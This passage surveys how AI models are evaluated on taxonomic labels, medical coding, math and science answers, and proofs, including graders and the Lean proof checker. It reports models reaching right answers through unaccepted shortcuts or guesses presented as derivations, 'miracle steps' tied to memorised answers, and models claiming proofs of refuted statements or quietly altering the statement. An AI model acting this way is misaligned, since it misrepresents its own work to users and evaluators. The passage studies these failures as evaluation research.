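HCA gives no credit for "conifer" when the answer is "Norway spruce". Hierarchical precision and recall do. Let anc(v) be the set that contains label v and everything above it, up to the root of the tree. For a predicted label p and a true label t,

hierarchical precision = |anc(p) ∩ anc(t)| / |anc(p)|

hierarchical recall = |anc(p) ∩ anc(t)| / |anc(t)|

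where the bars count the labels in a set. Precision is the fraction of what the prediction implies that is true. Recall is the fraction of the truth that the prediction covers.

Suppose the path to the right answer is plant, conifer, pine family, spruce, Norway spruce. The prediction "conifer" implies two labels, both on that path, so precision is 2/2 = 1 and recall is 2/5 = 0.4. The prediction "Scots pine" implies plant, conifer, pine family, pine and Scots pine. Three of these five labels are right, so precision and recall are both 0.6. Their harmonic mean, the usual way to combine them, is 0.57 for "conifer" and 0.6 for "Scots pine", so the false answer scores slightly higher than the true but vague one. Precision alone is a better measure for someone who wants to avoid false statements.

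*Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models* (Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues, 2025) used these scores to compare eight models that answered in free text. On photographs of plants and animals, GPT-4 came first on every measure except hierarchical precision and the combined score, where Qwen-VL-Chat, a much smaller open model, beat it. GPT-4 named species more often and was more often wrong about them. LLaVA came last on exact matches but had high precision, because its answers were vague and mostly true.

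These rankings depend on a program that assigns each free-text answer to a place in the tree. When Snæbjarnarson and colleagues checked 416 answers by hand, their best method had chosen exactly the right label for 47% of them. Many of the wrong labels were close to the right one, but small differences between models could still come from the program's errors. Hierarchical precision and recall also can't detect when a model gives the right leaf but a wrong ancestor, because they take the ancestors from the tree and so always score a right leaf as 1.

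Newer open models still lose most of their accuracy as labels get more specific. Rayeed and colleagues tested 18 of them in 2026, without answer options, on 100,000 images from ten groups of organisms. On average the models got the phylum right for 72.5% of images, the family for 38.2% and the scientific name for 12.3%. The best score for scientific names was 26.9%. The phylum score overstates the models' ability, since a program that always answered "Chordata", the phylum that includes all vertebrates, would be right for half the images. Giving the models four options to choose from raised their accuracy on common names from 3.9% to 64.5%.

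Rayeed and colleagues don't report HCA, but their averages show that the first kind of failure also occurs without answer options. Qwen2.5-VL-7B named the right family for 54.1% of images but the right class for only 50.4%. So on at least 3.7% of images it got the family right and the class wrong, even though each family belongs to only one class. Some of these errors may come from the answer key, which lists some fish under the class Teleostei and others under Actinopterygii. Most classifications place Teleostei within Actinopterygii, so a reasonable answer can be marked wrong.

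Medical coding is a text version of the same task. Hospitals record diagnoses with ICD-10 codes, in which longer codes are more specific. M25.56 stands for pain in the knee, M25.561 for the right knee and M25.562 for the left. Each broader label is the beginning of the full code, so a correct code can't have a wrong ancestor. The only possible mismatch is a wrong code with a correct ancestor.

Medical coding models commonly get the broad category right but the exact code wrong. *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026) reports that a fine-tuned model's performance held steady from the broad category through finer groupings and dropped mainly at the exact code. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that when German tumor diagnoses lacked the detail needed to determine the full code, fine-tuned models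 still got the three-character category right in 92% to 100% of cases. Models can also fail at much broader levels. In *Evaluating Hierarchical Clinical Document Classification Using Reasoning-Based LLMs* (2025), DeepSeek Chat scored 41% on a combined measure of precision and recall at the third level of the code for heart attacks, and failed completely at the fourth and fifth.

How much a near miss matters depends on the diagnosis. One model in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models* (2025) gave M25.561, the code for pain in the right knee, to a patient with pain in the left knee. Three of the four labels from M25 down are correct, so hierarchical precision and recall are both 0.75, which is high for a code that specifies the wrong leg.

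## Mathematics and science problems scored by the final answer

Evaluators can check each broader label against a taxonomy, but they have no similar reference for the steps of a mathematics or science solution. Someone has to read the argument and judge whether it holds, so the measured share of right answers with bad reasoning depends partly on how strict that reader is.

### Olympiad problems

Guo and colleagues took 146 problems with definite answers from three sources. Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, wrote the solutions. Three graders reviewed each label in turn. The models got 80.1% of the answers right, and 49.6% of those right answers had sound reasoning. The counts of sound solutions below are calculated from the published percentages.

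| Source | Problems | Right answers | Right and sound | Hidden-error share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Mathematical Olympiad, preliminary contest | 59 | 52 | 28 | 46% |
| OpenMathReasoning, high-school olympiad problems | 56 | 52 | 30 | 42% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 31 | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| All | 146 | 117 | 58 | 50% |

None of the 13 correct answers to IMO problems had a sound argument behind it. The sample is small, and if a fifth of such answers had sound arguments, a sample of 13 would still contain none about 5% of the time. But the result is plausible, because a few small cases often suggest the answer to these problems, and the hard part is proving that no other answer is possible.

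The paper's introduction gives 57.7% as the share of OpenMathReasoning solutions with flaws. In the results table, 57.7% is the share of right answers with sound reasoning, which leaves 42% with flaws. The introduction seems to have swapped the two shares.

The table also gives g, the chance that unsound reasoning still reaches the right answer. Of the 88 solutions with unsound reasoning, 59 had the right answer, so g is 67%, three times the 22% in Yeadon and colleagues' physics study. Blind guessing can't produce a rate that high on open questions. More likely, many of the failed solutions had the right idea but an incomplete argument. The graders' categories support this explanation. Graders named a logical fallacy as the main fault in 60% of flawed solutions and guessing, which includes spotting a pattern without proving it, in 34%. That leaves about 6% for everything else, including calculation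 errors.

### Solution hacking

Guo and colleagues' graders asked whether each step followed from the ones before. Ren and colleagues asked whether the model had used the skill that the question was there to test. They call a right answer a "solution hack" if, at an essential step, the model replaces that skill with a shortcut that experts in the field would not accept. They apply three tests:

1. Does the shortcut replace a step that the question is there to test? Guessing an incidental value on the way doesn't count.
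2. Does it bypass the skill? A valid method that differs from the reference solution is fine.
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

Two chemistry cases show when Ren and colleagues accept a solution that tries out candidates. In both, the model had to identify a metal salt. They accept the solution that first used the data to derive an equation any candidate had to satisfy, then proposed iron, checked every condition and used the equation to exclude the other candidates. They do not accept the other solution, in which the model proposed thallium sulfate from memory and confirmed that it is 81% metal by mass, as the question required. The model never calculated the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%), so nothing in the solution excluded them.

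To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues had experts label 300 solutions, with one expert per solution. The experts found shortcuts in 35.2%, but this doesn't estimate the usual rate because the researchers had deliberately included extra solutions that a model judge had already flagged. They used the labels to tune and test a panel of three model judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2. The panel flags a solution if at least two judges call it a shortcut. No model judges its own work, so when a panel member wrote the solution, the other two must agree. The panel matched the experts on 75% of the solutions. It missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged, so Ren and colleagues regard its rates as lower bounds.

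The panel then judged 3,528 solutions by eleven models to competition problems and to questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Ren and colleagues propose derivation-adjusted accuracy, a gated score with a single check, which credits a right answer only if the panel finds no shortcut. The table shows seven of the models. The last two columns are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right answers | Derivation-adjusted accuracy | Shortcuts, all solutions | Shortcuts, right answers | Right after a shortcut | Right without one |
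|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 38.0% | 22.0% | 21.0% | 46% | 49% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 41.7% | 12.3% | 11.0% | 42% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 40.4% | 14.1% | 8.2% | 26% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0% | 33.1% | 20.9% | 21.2% | 43% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 26.0% | 38.2% | 23.7% | 21% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6% | 15.8% | 35.7% | 19.0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 5.7% | 60.4% | 44.1% | 7% | 14% |

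Across all eleven models, the panel flagged between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers. When shortcuts are taken into account, GPT-5.5 falls from first to third and Kimi-K3 moves into first. Gemini rises from fifth to second, but it had an advantage as a panel member, because flagging a panel member's solution takes two votes out of two, while flagging any other model's takes two out of three.

The share of shortcuts among right answers rises steeply only for the two weakest models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 (28.8%). There is little trend among the other nine, although Ren and colleagues write that the share grows steeply as models weaken. GPT-5.2, for example, has less than half the accuracy of GPT-5.5 but about the same share. As the last two columns show, GPT-5.5 takes fewer shortcuts, but its shortcuts are far more likely to end in the right answer, and the two effects nearly cancel. Its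 shortcuts are almost as likely to succeed as its derivations.

Problem difficulty has a clearer effect. Of all solutions, the panel flagged 2.2% of those to easy textbook problems (some from the MATH-500 benchmark), 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. These figures overstate the effect because only strong models attempted the easy problems, while weak models such as GPT-4.1 also attempted the harder ones. With only the strongest version of each model family, the rates still rise from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

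Newer versions mostly take fewer shortcuts. Ren and colleagues gave the same 289 problems to successive versions from three model families, with a different outside judge for each family. The judges flagged 49.5% of all solutions from GPT-5.1 and 37.0% from GPT-5.4, and 20.7% from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.4% from Gemini 3.1 Pro. For Claude, the share fell from 50.3% with Opus 4.5 to 20.4% with Opus 4.7, then rose to 35.2% with Opus 4.8, which was also less accurate. Because the judges differed, these figures can't be used to rank the families.

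### The six primes again

One of Ren and colleagues' main examples, the search for six consecutive primes with a given product, does not meet their definition. Prime factorization is unique, so finding a match proves the answer correct, which is all the third test requires.

Ren and colleagues object that the model "verifies only that the discovered candidate matches the given product". That check is conclusive here, so their objection must be that search isn't an accepted method for this question, though it is hard to see what other method would be. The question gives a product and asks for the factors, and the model used the product's sixth root to decide where to look, which is the useful idea in this problem.

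If the examiners wanted to test deeper number theory, the question is faulty because it can be solved without it. One remedy is to ask for the derivation explicitly, as some questions in *PHYRD* do. Its graders then accept any valid derivation, but not a correct formula alone.

In the thallium case, by contrast, the model's argument left other salts possible however well or badly the question was designed, so the reasoning itself was faulty. Only the third test separates these two situations, because the first two depend on what the examiner had in mind.

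Cases like the primes are probably a minority. Of the 682 flagged solutions that Ren and colleagues sorted by type, about 11% used numerical search or enumeration, and about 72% were guesses at a formula or an answer. The sorting is rough, since an expert and an earlier version of the judge chose the same type for fewer than half of the 67 shortcuts that both had flagged. The guesses also include some answers that models recalled correctly. Asked to derive the shape of a hanging elastic rope, one model recalled that it is a parabola, wrote "I've seen this" and added a two-line justification. The answer was right, but the solution gives no evidence that the model could have derived it.

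### What happens when a prompt forbids shortcuts

If models can derive the answers they reach by shortcuts, they should do so when a prompt forbids shortcuts. Ren and colleagues tried four such prompts on the three panel models, using hard problems from all three subjects. Each let the model decline to answer. The strictest required the model to name its method in advance, mark every key step as derived or guessed, and decline if it had guessed any of them.

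Under that prompt, the flagged share of solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and the models declined 22.5% of the time. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, while derivation-adjusted accuracy fell only from 34.7% to 31.3%. Ren and colleagues conclude that the lost accuracy had come mostly from shortcuts rather than ability.

The figures support a weaker version of that. Of the 8.2 points of accuracy lost, 4.8 had come from shortcuts. The other 3.4 were a net loss of correct answers reached without shortcuts, so the prompt also kept models from answering some problems they could solve properly. In physics, where few correct answers had come from shortcuts, derivation-adjusted accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.9%.

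A milder prompt that only listed the banned shortcuts lowered accuracy to 38.3% but left derivation-adjusted accuracy unchanged at 34.8%, so the whole net loss came from answers reached by shortcuts. On competition mathematics, a prompt that required proof that no other answer was possible raised derivation-adjusted accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%, so at least some shortcuts there had replaced derivations the models could produce.

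Part of the fall in flagged solutions may come from changes in wording without better reasoning. Ren and colleagues built the prompts and the panel from the same expert labels, so a prompt that describes what the panel looks for may also teach a model to present a shortcut as a derivation.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

A model can also have the answer before it starts to reason. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied a small model that they had trained with rewards for correct final answers. Annotators read its solutions with correct final answers on four mathematics benchmarks and sorted 131 faults into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was using an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, like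 the paper's example of cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

The type that gives the paper its title, the Miracle Step, had 21 cases. In these, the model suddenly writes the right expression after work that doesn't lead to it. One problem asks for every pair of functions f and g that satisfies a certain equation for all positive integers n. The model tries two pairs, and both fail. It then proposes f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, which is correct, without showing how it found the pair. It checks the equation only for n = 1, and its argument that no other pair works contains a false calculation.

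To find out where such answers come from, Mang and colleagues had the model answer without writing any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the right answer for between 33% and 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. On one of these benchmarks, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 different random guesses would include the right answer about 6% of the time. The model's 64 answers included the right one for 83% of problems with a Miracle Step and 63% of problems with other faults.

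Mang and colleagues think the model partly remembers answers from its training data, though they acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. A model with the right answer somewhere among 64 candidates may not be able to pick it out, but it depends much less on its reasoning to reach that answer. This is one way g can be high even when the answer space is large.

They also tested stronger models on 32 questions, chosen because the small model had sometimes answered them correctly but never with valid reasoning. GPT-5 had faulty reasoning in 4 of its 29 correct answers (14%), Gemini 2.5 Pro in 8 of 27 (30%), Claude Sonnet 4 in 11 of 26 (42%) and o4-mini in 12 of 25 (48%). Because the questions were chosen to invite this failure, the rates are a poor guide to ordinary tests, but they do show large differences between models on the same questions.

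### A very high rate and a very low one

The highest rates come from small, older models. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 pieces of written reasoning from Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The questions were school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice science (ARC) and factual questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). Three model judges gave each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani called the reasoning flawed if the average score was below 0.8.

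| Questions | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 83.8% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| GSM8K | 62.7% | 59.2% | 44.3% |
| ARC | 61.4% | 47.0% | 45.8% |
| Average of the three | 69.3% | 55.2% | 50.2% |

The entries are the shares of right answers with flawed reasoning. They are hard to compare with other rates because of the threshold for counting a solution as flawed. A two-step solution with one partly flawed step averages 0.75 and counts as flawed, while a five-step solution with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and does not. The paper reports substantial agreement among the three model judges on 500 steps, but the judges can agree and still be wrong.

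Advani suggests that Qwen, the strongest of the three, has the highest rate because it writes longer solutions with more room for error. The paper opens with a made-up example in which a model finds 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 and gets 12, the correct answer. Multiplying 80 by 0.2 gives 16, so the model's two errors cancel out.

*Evaluating the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Underrepresented Mathematics Competition Problems* (Golladay and Bani Yaghoub, 2025) found few or no right answers with wrong reasoning when it tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 on 30 problems from a Missouri college contest. Together, the models gave 50 right answers with correct reasoning. The results table lists two more solutions as wrong answers with correct reasoning, but according to the text, there were none of that kind. If those two were actually right answers with wrong reasoning,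 then 2 of the 52 right answers (4%) hid wrong reasoning. If the table's label is correct, none did.

This rate is low even though GPT-4o-mini solved fewer than a third of the problems. When these models reasoned badly, they almost always got the answer wrong too. Many of the problems have answers that are hard to guess, such as the value of a definite integral, and Golladay and Bani Yaghoub picked an obscure contest so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training.

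### Mismatches in both directions

Models can also reason correctly and then give a wrong final answer. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, models worked through chains of logical operations with unfamiliar names. Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers on one set of problems, and its reasoning was correct in all 31 cases.

*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. One model attempted 160 puzzles three times each, and another judged from the written reasoning whether it had understood the idea. Understanding and result didn't match in 38% of the 480 attempts. That figure includes both right answers with flawed reasoning and wrong answers with sound understanding, so it can't be used to calculate how often right answers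 hid errors.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to draw the grid that solves each puzzle and state the rule behind it. Human raters classified each rule as intended, unintended but consistent with the examples, or wrong. When OpenAI's o3 received the puzzles as text, 27% of its correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule. For human participants, who saw the puzzles as pictures, the figure was about 7%, or 9% if unclear rules are excluded.

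In their data, o3 working with text produced the correct grid without the intended rule on about 21% of puzzles, and found the intended rule but produced a wrong grid on about 2%. With pictures, the rates were about 9% and 20%. The combined rates are close, at 23% and 28%, but they hide a difference in direction. The grid score overstates what o3 understood with text and understates it with pictures, where o3 often found the right idea and then misread or misdrew the grid.

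Most of the rules in the 27% fit the examples. In one puzzle, the output is the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the rarest colors, sorted them by their code numbers and took the second. This worked on every example and on the test grid. Beger and colleagues describe such rules as different from what people would see, not as incorrect. Only 6% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that failed on the examples.

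Unlike the search for the six primes, a rule of this kind can fail on the next grid, so adding test grids to each puzzle can expose it without anyone reading the reasoning. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) introduced 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual grids right, but no model solved all ten grids on more than 24% of the puzzles. A failure doesn't always mean that the model had the wrong rule, since it can also make a mistake while copying out a large grid.

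### Why the rates differ so much

| Study | What counts as flawed | Who judged | Share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golladay and Bani Yaghoub | wrong reasoning | experts | 0–4% |
| Ren and colleagues | a shortcut around the tested skill | panel of models | 8–44% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | any false step | physicists and models | 16% |
| Beger and colleagues, o3 with text | an unintended or wrong rule | people | 27% |
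| Guo and colleagues | any gap or error | mathematics graduate students | 50% |
| Advani | average step score below 0.8 | three models | 50–69% |

How strictly errors are defined has the most obvious effect, because it can change the rate while the solutions stay the same. When only wrong rules count, o3's rate falls from 27% to 6%. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), several models looked for defects in Nemotron 3 Super's solutions to problems from the 2026 AIME contest. Solutions with correct answers averaged 0.99 defects each but only 0.17 fatal ones, so at most 17% of them contained a fatal defect.

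Checking for incorrect steps can also flag different solutions than checking for shortcuts, since a careful numerical search may contain no false step and a derivation without a shortcut may contain several. Ren and colleagues ran a checker that looks for incorrect steps on solutions with right answers that their panel had already judged for shortcuts. It found an error in 53% of the 117 solutions without a shortcut, and no error in 15% of the 109 with one.

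Harder problems raise the hidden-error share even when the standard stays fixed, as they did when Guo and colleagues moved from national contests to the IMO. The effect of model strength is less predictable, because stronger models reason soundly more often, which lowers the share, but are also more likely to reach the right answer when their reasoning is unsound, which raises it. These effects largely offset each other between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, which have nearly the same share.

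The evidence on answer format is mixed. Ren and colleagues' panel flagged 42% of solutions to the mathematics questions in Humanity's Last Exam but only 16% on PHYBench, a physics benchmark that is also among the hardest. Ren and colleagues suggest that whole numbers are easier to guess and check than the formulas PHYBench asks for. By contrast, Advani found a lower rate on multiple-choice science questions (51%) than on open factual ones (68%). Having fewer possible answers makes lucky guesses more likely, but on a factual question a model may reproduce a memorized answer regardless of the reasoning it writes.

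## Grading the whole proof

Unlike the answer-only tests in the previous section, proof contests such as the IMO and the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) grade the reasoning. Some of their problems have no final answer, and in others the answer earns little credit. For example, a 2024 IMO problem asks for every pair of positive integers a and b that meets a certain condition. The only such pair, a = b = 1, is easy to guess, and nearly all the marks are for proving that it is the only one.

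### How a marking scheme works

Graders at these contests give each problem 0 to 7 points, using a marking scheme that sets out what each part of a proof is worth. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, print one for a 2025 USAMO problem. The task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that is not a real number. A solution earns

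- 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case;
- 2 points for showing that two of n smaller polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position (each has one somewhere, and there are only n − 2 possible positions);
- 2 points for deducing that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row;
- 2 points for proving that the roots of such a polynomial can't all be real and distinct.

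The scheme also caps the total at 6 points if the solution never justifies the reduction, 5 if the last part is flawed, and 3 if the solution stops after the second part. Quoting theorems or working through particular examples earns no points.

Without its last part, the proof doesn't establish the conclusion. A gated score would be zero, but the marking scheme allows 5 out of 7, or 71%. A model's average can therefore be high even if few of its proofs are complete.

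A pass mark keeps partial credit for a flawed proof from counting as success. In *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts scored proofs of 272 university-level problems from 0 to 1, and a proof passed only if it scored at least 0.9, which allows minor gaps in the exposition. A well-organized proof that confuses two kinds of convergence might get 0.75 and fail. Such near misses were common on analysis problems, where models often averaged about 0.88 but passed less often than that average suggests.

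Neither standard requires a proof to follow the reference solution. Ma and colleagues told their graders to treat the marking scheme as a guide and to credit valid alternatives, which leaves room for judgment. When more than one expert graded the same solution, their scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

### From under 5% to full marks

In early 2025, models that did well on answer-only contests did very badly on proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), experts graded models' solutions to that year's USAMO. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%.

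*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng et al., 2025) reports a similar gap. Its benchmark, IneqMath, turns inequality proofs into questions with a checkable answer, such as the best possible constant in an inequality. One model judge checks the answer, and four others look for arguments from special cases, logical gaps, unjustified approximations and calculation errors. The main measure, a gated score, credits a solution only if all five judges approve. OpenAI's o1, one of the best models then available, scored under 10%, and the largest drop from answer accuracy to gated accuracy for any model was 65.5 percentage points. Part of that drop may come from judging errors, since each additional judge is another chance to reject a sound solution.

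By late 2025, the gap between answer and proof scores depended heavily on the model. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong et al., Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced IMO-Bench, which has separate sets of problems for answers and proofs. Gemini Deep Think scored 80.0% on the answers and 65.7% on the harder proofs. The best scores from models outside the Gemini family were 73.1% and 23.3%.

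Dekoninck and colleagues run MathArena, a platform that tests models on new mathematics problems. They report these scores for models released up to spring 2026:

| Model | Answer-only contests | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.1% | 60.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 72.5% | 51.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
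| Step 3.5 Flash | 66.1% | 44.6% |

The two OpenAI models did better on proofs than on answers, probably because the first column includes problems chosen because earlier models had failed to solve them. The other five models scored 11 to 31 points lower on proofs than on answers. Answer scores are also a poor guide to proof scores. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are 4 points apart on answers and 48 apart on proofs. The USAMO has only six problems, and Dekoninck and colleagues warn against using such small contests to rank models, but a 48-point difference is hard to attribute to chance.

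IMO scores rose just as quickly. In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each earned 35 of 42 points. In July 2026, a model from the Chinese company RedNote earned all 42, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote's AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Huawei announced a perfect score the same week, according to GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*. The companies received the problems after the human contestants had finished, and RedNote says the IMO organizers graded the solutions. Seven of the 666 human contestants earned full marks.

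The best models can therefore write complete proofs of contest problems. Guo and colleagues found no sound argument behind 13 correct IMO answers, but they tested open models from 2025, and their result no longer describes the strongest systems.

These systems may still reason unsoundly when a test requires only an answer. Ren and colleagues' panel flagged shortcuts in 21% of GPT-5.5's right answers. Many of those questions were harder than olympiad problems, but the answer-only format may also have encouraged shortcuts. The USAMO requires a proof, so a model that guesses the answer loses most of the points.

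### Proofs of research problems

Research problems are harder to grade as well as to solve, because there is often no marking scheme and only a few specialists can judge the argument. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, a set of ten questions from their own research, and held back the proofs. Google DeepMind reported that most of the experts consulted judged that its research agent, Aletheia, had solved six of the questions, though they disagreed about one of the six. OpenAI at first thought its proof for the second question was probably correct, but changed its mind after outside mathematicians analyzed it.

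Dekoninck and colleagues have since replaced their proof contests with research-level tests that don't require experts to grade every proof. In one of these, BrokenArXiv, the model must try to prove a statement that a recent paper has refuted. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the grader only has to read what the model claims. The model scores 0 out of 3 for claiming to prove the original statement, 1 for proving a changed statement without admitting the change, 2 for admitting failure, and 3 for pointing out that the statement is false.

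On the August 2026 questions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave 168 responses and never claimed to have proved a false statement. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not find a proof in the other 91.

Other strong models do much worse. On the October questions, Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, when always giving up would have scored 66.7%. An average that low means that at least 40% of its responses scored 0 or 1, by claiming to prove either the false statement or an altered version that was still false or that the model didn't say it had altered. In the same month, it correctly answered 83% of MathArena's research-level questions that ask only for a final answer. A model can therefore score well on final answers at this level and still often claim proofs that don't exist.

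### Models as graders

Researchers have tried to save experts' time by having models grade proofs. Ma and colleagues had five experts grade 435 model-written solutions to 145 contest problems, then compared their scores with those of various model graders. Without any supporting material, OpenAI's o3 gave scores that differed from the experts' by 1.68 points out of 7 on average and were 0.92 points too high overall. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, the average error fell to 0.96 and the scores were no longer too high overall. The marking scheme alone reduced the average error to 1.07, while the reference solution alone reduced it to 1.33.

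The final system, ProofGrader, combines several grading runs and reduces the average error to 0.926 points, though its error on a single proof can be larger. In single runs with the same materials, o3 was within one point of the experts' grade for 76.5% of solutions and further off for the rest. Its overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out, so a model's average grade over many proofs is more reliable than its grade on any one.

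Ma and colleagues also tested whether ProofGrader could pick the best of 16 attempts at the same problem. The proofs it picked averaged 4.14 points, compared with 2.48 for a grader that only labels proofs right or wrong and 4.62 for human experts. ProofGrader closed 78% of the gap between that grader and the experts. Partial credit helps because it separates a nearly complete proof from a hopeless one when both are wrong. The experts' picks still averaged well below the full 7 points, so for many problems none of the 16 attempts can have been complete.

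Gonzalez and colleagues compared seven model judges with human experts and found that all seven passed many flawed proofs. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. GPT-5.2 Pro, the judge closest to the experts across most subjects, still passed 38.0% of the proofs they had failed. It passed about 74 of every 100 proofs, and the experts had failed about 12 of those 74, or roughly one in six.

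An overall pass rate can hide such errors. DeepSeek-V3's pass rate of 72.2% was closer to the experts' rate than any other judge's. But it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and rejected 12.3% of the sound ones, and these errors partly offset each other in the overall rate.

The judges' errors also varied by subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's grades were 0.36 too high on the scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3's were 0.14 too low, apparently because the model required derivations for standard steps that experts accept without them.

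Telling a judge to be stricter made little difference. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalized using advanced theorems without deriving them, the correlation between its grades and the experts' fell from 0.69 to 0.67. This is compatible with the large benefit that Ma and colleagues found from marking schemes, because they compared a grader that had a scheme with one that had none, while GPT-5.2 Pro had a detailed rubric in both conditions.

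Dekoninck and colleagues had three models grade each solution to the 2026 USAMO, then reviewed every solution by hand. When the three scores were close, they used the lowest, because model judges tend to be generous. The table compares each judge's grades with the final ones.

| Proofs written by | Final grade | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | GPT-5.4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
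| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 66.1% | 58.9% | 47.0% |

All three judges graded GPT-5.4's nearly perfect proofs accurately. On the weakest set of proofs, Gemini's scores were 19 points too high and Claude's were 12 points too high. Testing a judge mostly on good proofs therefore overstates its accuracy.

GPT-5.4 matched the final grades almost exactly, but the comparison favors the jury because the human reviewers could read the judges' explanations while they worked. For the two geometry problems, where many solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers assumed that the judges had found every relevant fault, so they would have missed any error that all three judges missed. The marking schemes also took a lot of human work. The researchers substantially rewrote most of Gemini's drafts, and small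 problems of phrasing still misled the judges.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* They took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USAMO and planted errors by hand, each meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points. This produced 48 solutions. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for identical grades and 0 for chance agreement, and penalizes large differences more than small ones. Two human experts reached 0.76. Models stayed below 0.70 with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. Even with both aids, and with the most common of 16 grades as the final grade, Gemini 3 Pro's grades were on average 1.4 points too high and Kimi K2.5's were 2.2 points too high.

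Planted errors are probably harder to catch than most of the errors models make unprompted, because the rest of the proof is polished and correct. Taşaltı and colleagues' judges also had trouble catching a single altered number in a sound solution. But this kind of test becomes more relevant as models improve, since more of their proofs will be sound except for one subtle fault. None of the four models that Ospanov and colleagues examine in most detail was among the strongest available when the study appeared, so newer judges may do better.

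The researchers improved the grading with a method called MABGrader. A model first argues for each possible grade from 0 to 7, and then rates how fair those arguments are. An algorithm directs more ratings to grades that look promising or have had few ratings. Compared with a majority vote using ProofGrader's prompt, this raised kappa from 0.46 to 0.63 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 0.41 to 0.57 for the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Kappa stayed at 0.66 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which a new research result doesn't have.

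### Proof checkers

Proof checkers verify each step without relying on a grader's judgment. In Lean, the most widely used one for this purpose, a person or a model writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program accepts the proof only if every inference follows from the rules. If the checker works correctly, a proof with a wrong step cannot pass, so both g and the hidden-error share are zero in the formula for hidden errors.

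The remaining risk is that the formal theorem doesn't mean what its author intended. For example, the claim that some whole number n satisfies n − 1 = n is false in ordinary arithmetic. But Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtraction stops there, so 0 − 1 = 0. If the author declares n to be a natural number, the claim becomes true and Lean will accept a proof of it. Contradictory assumptions cause the same problem. No prime number is divisible by 4, so a theorem about "every prime divisible by 4" is provable whatever it asserts.

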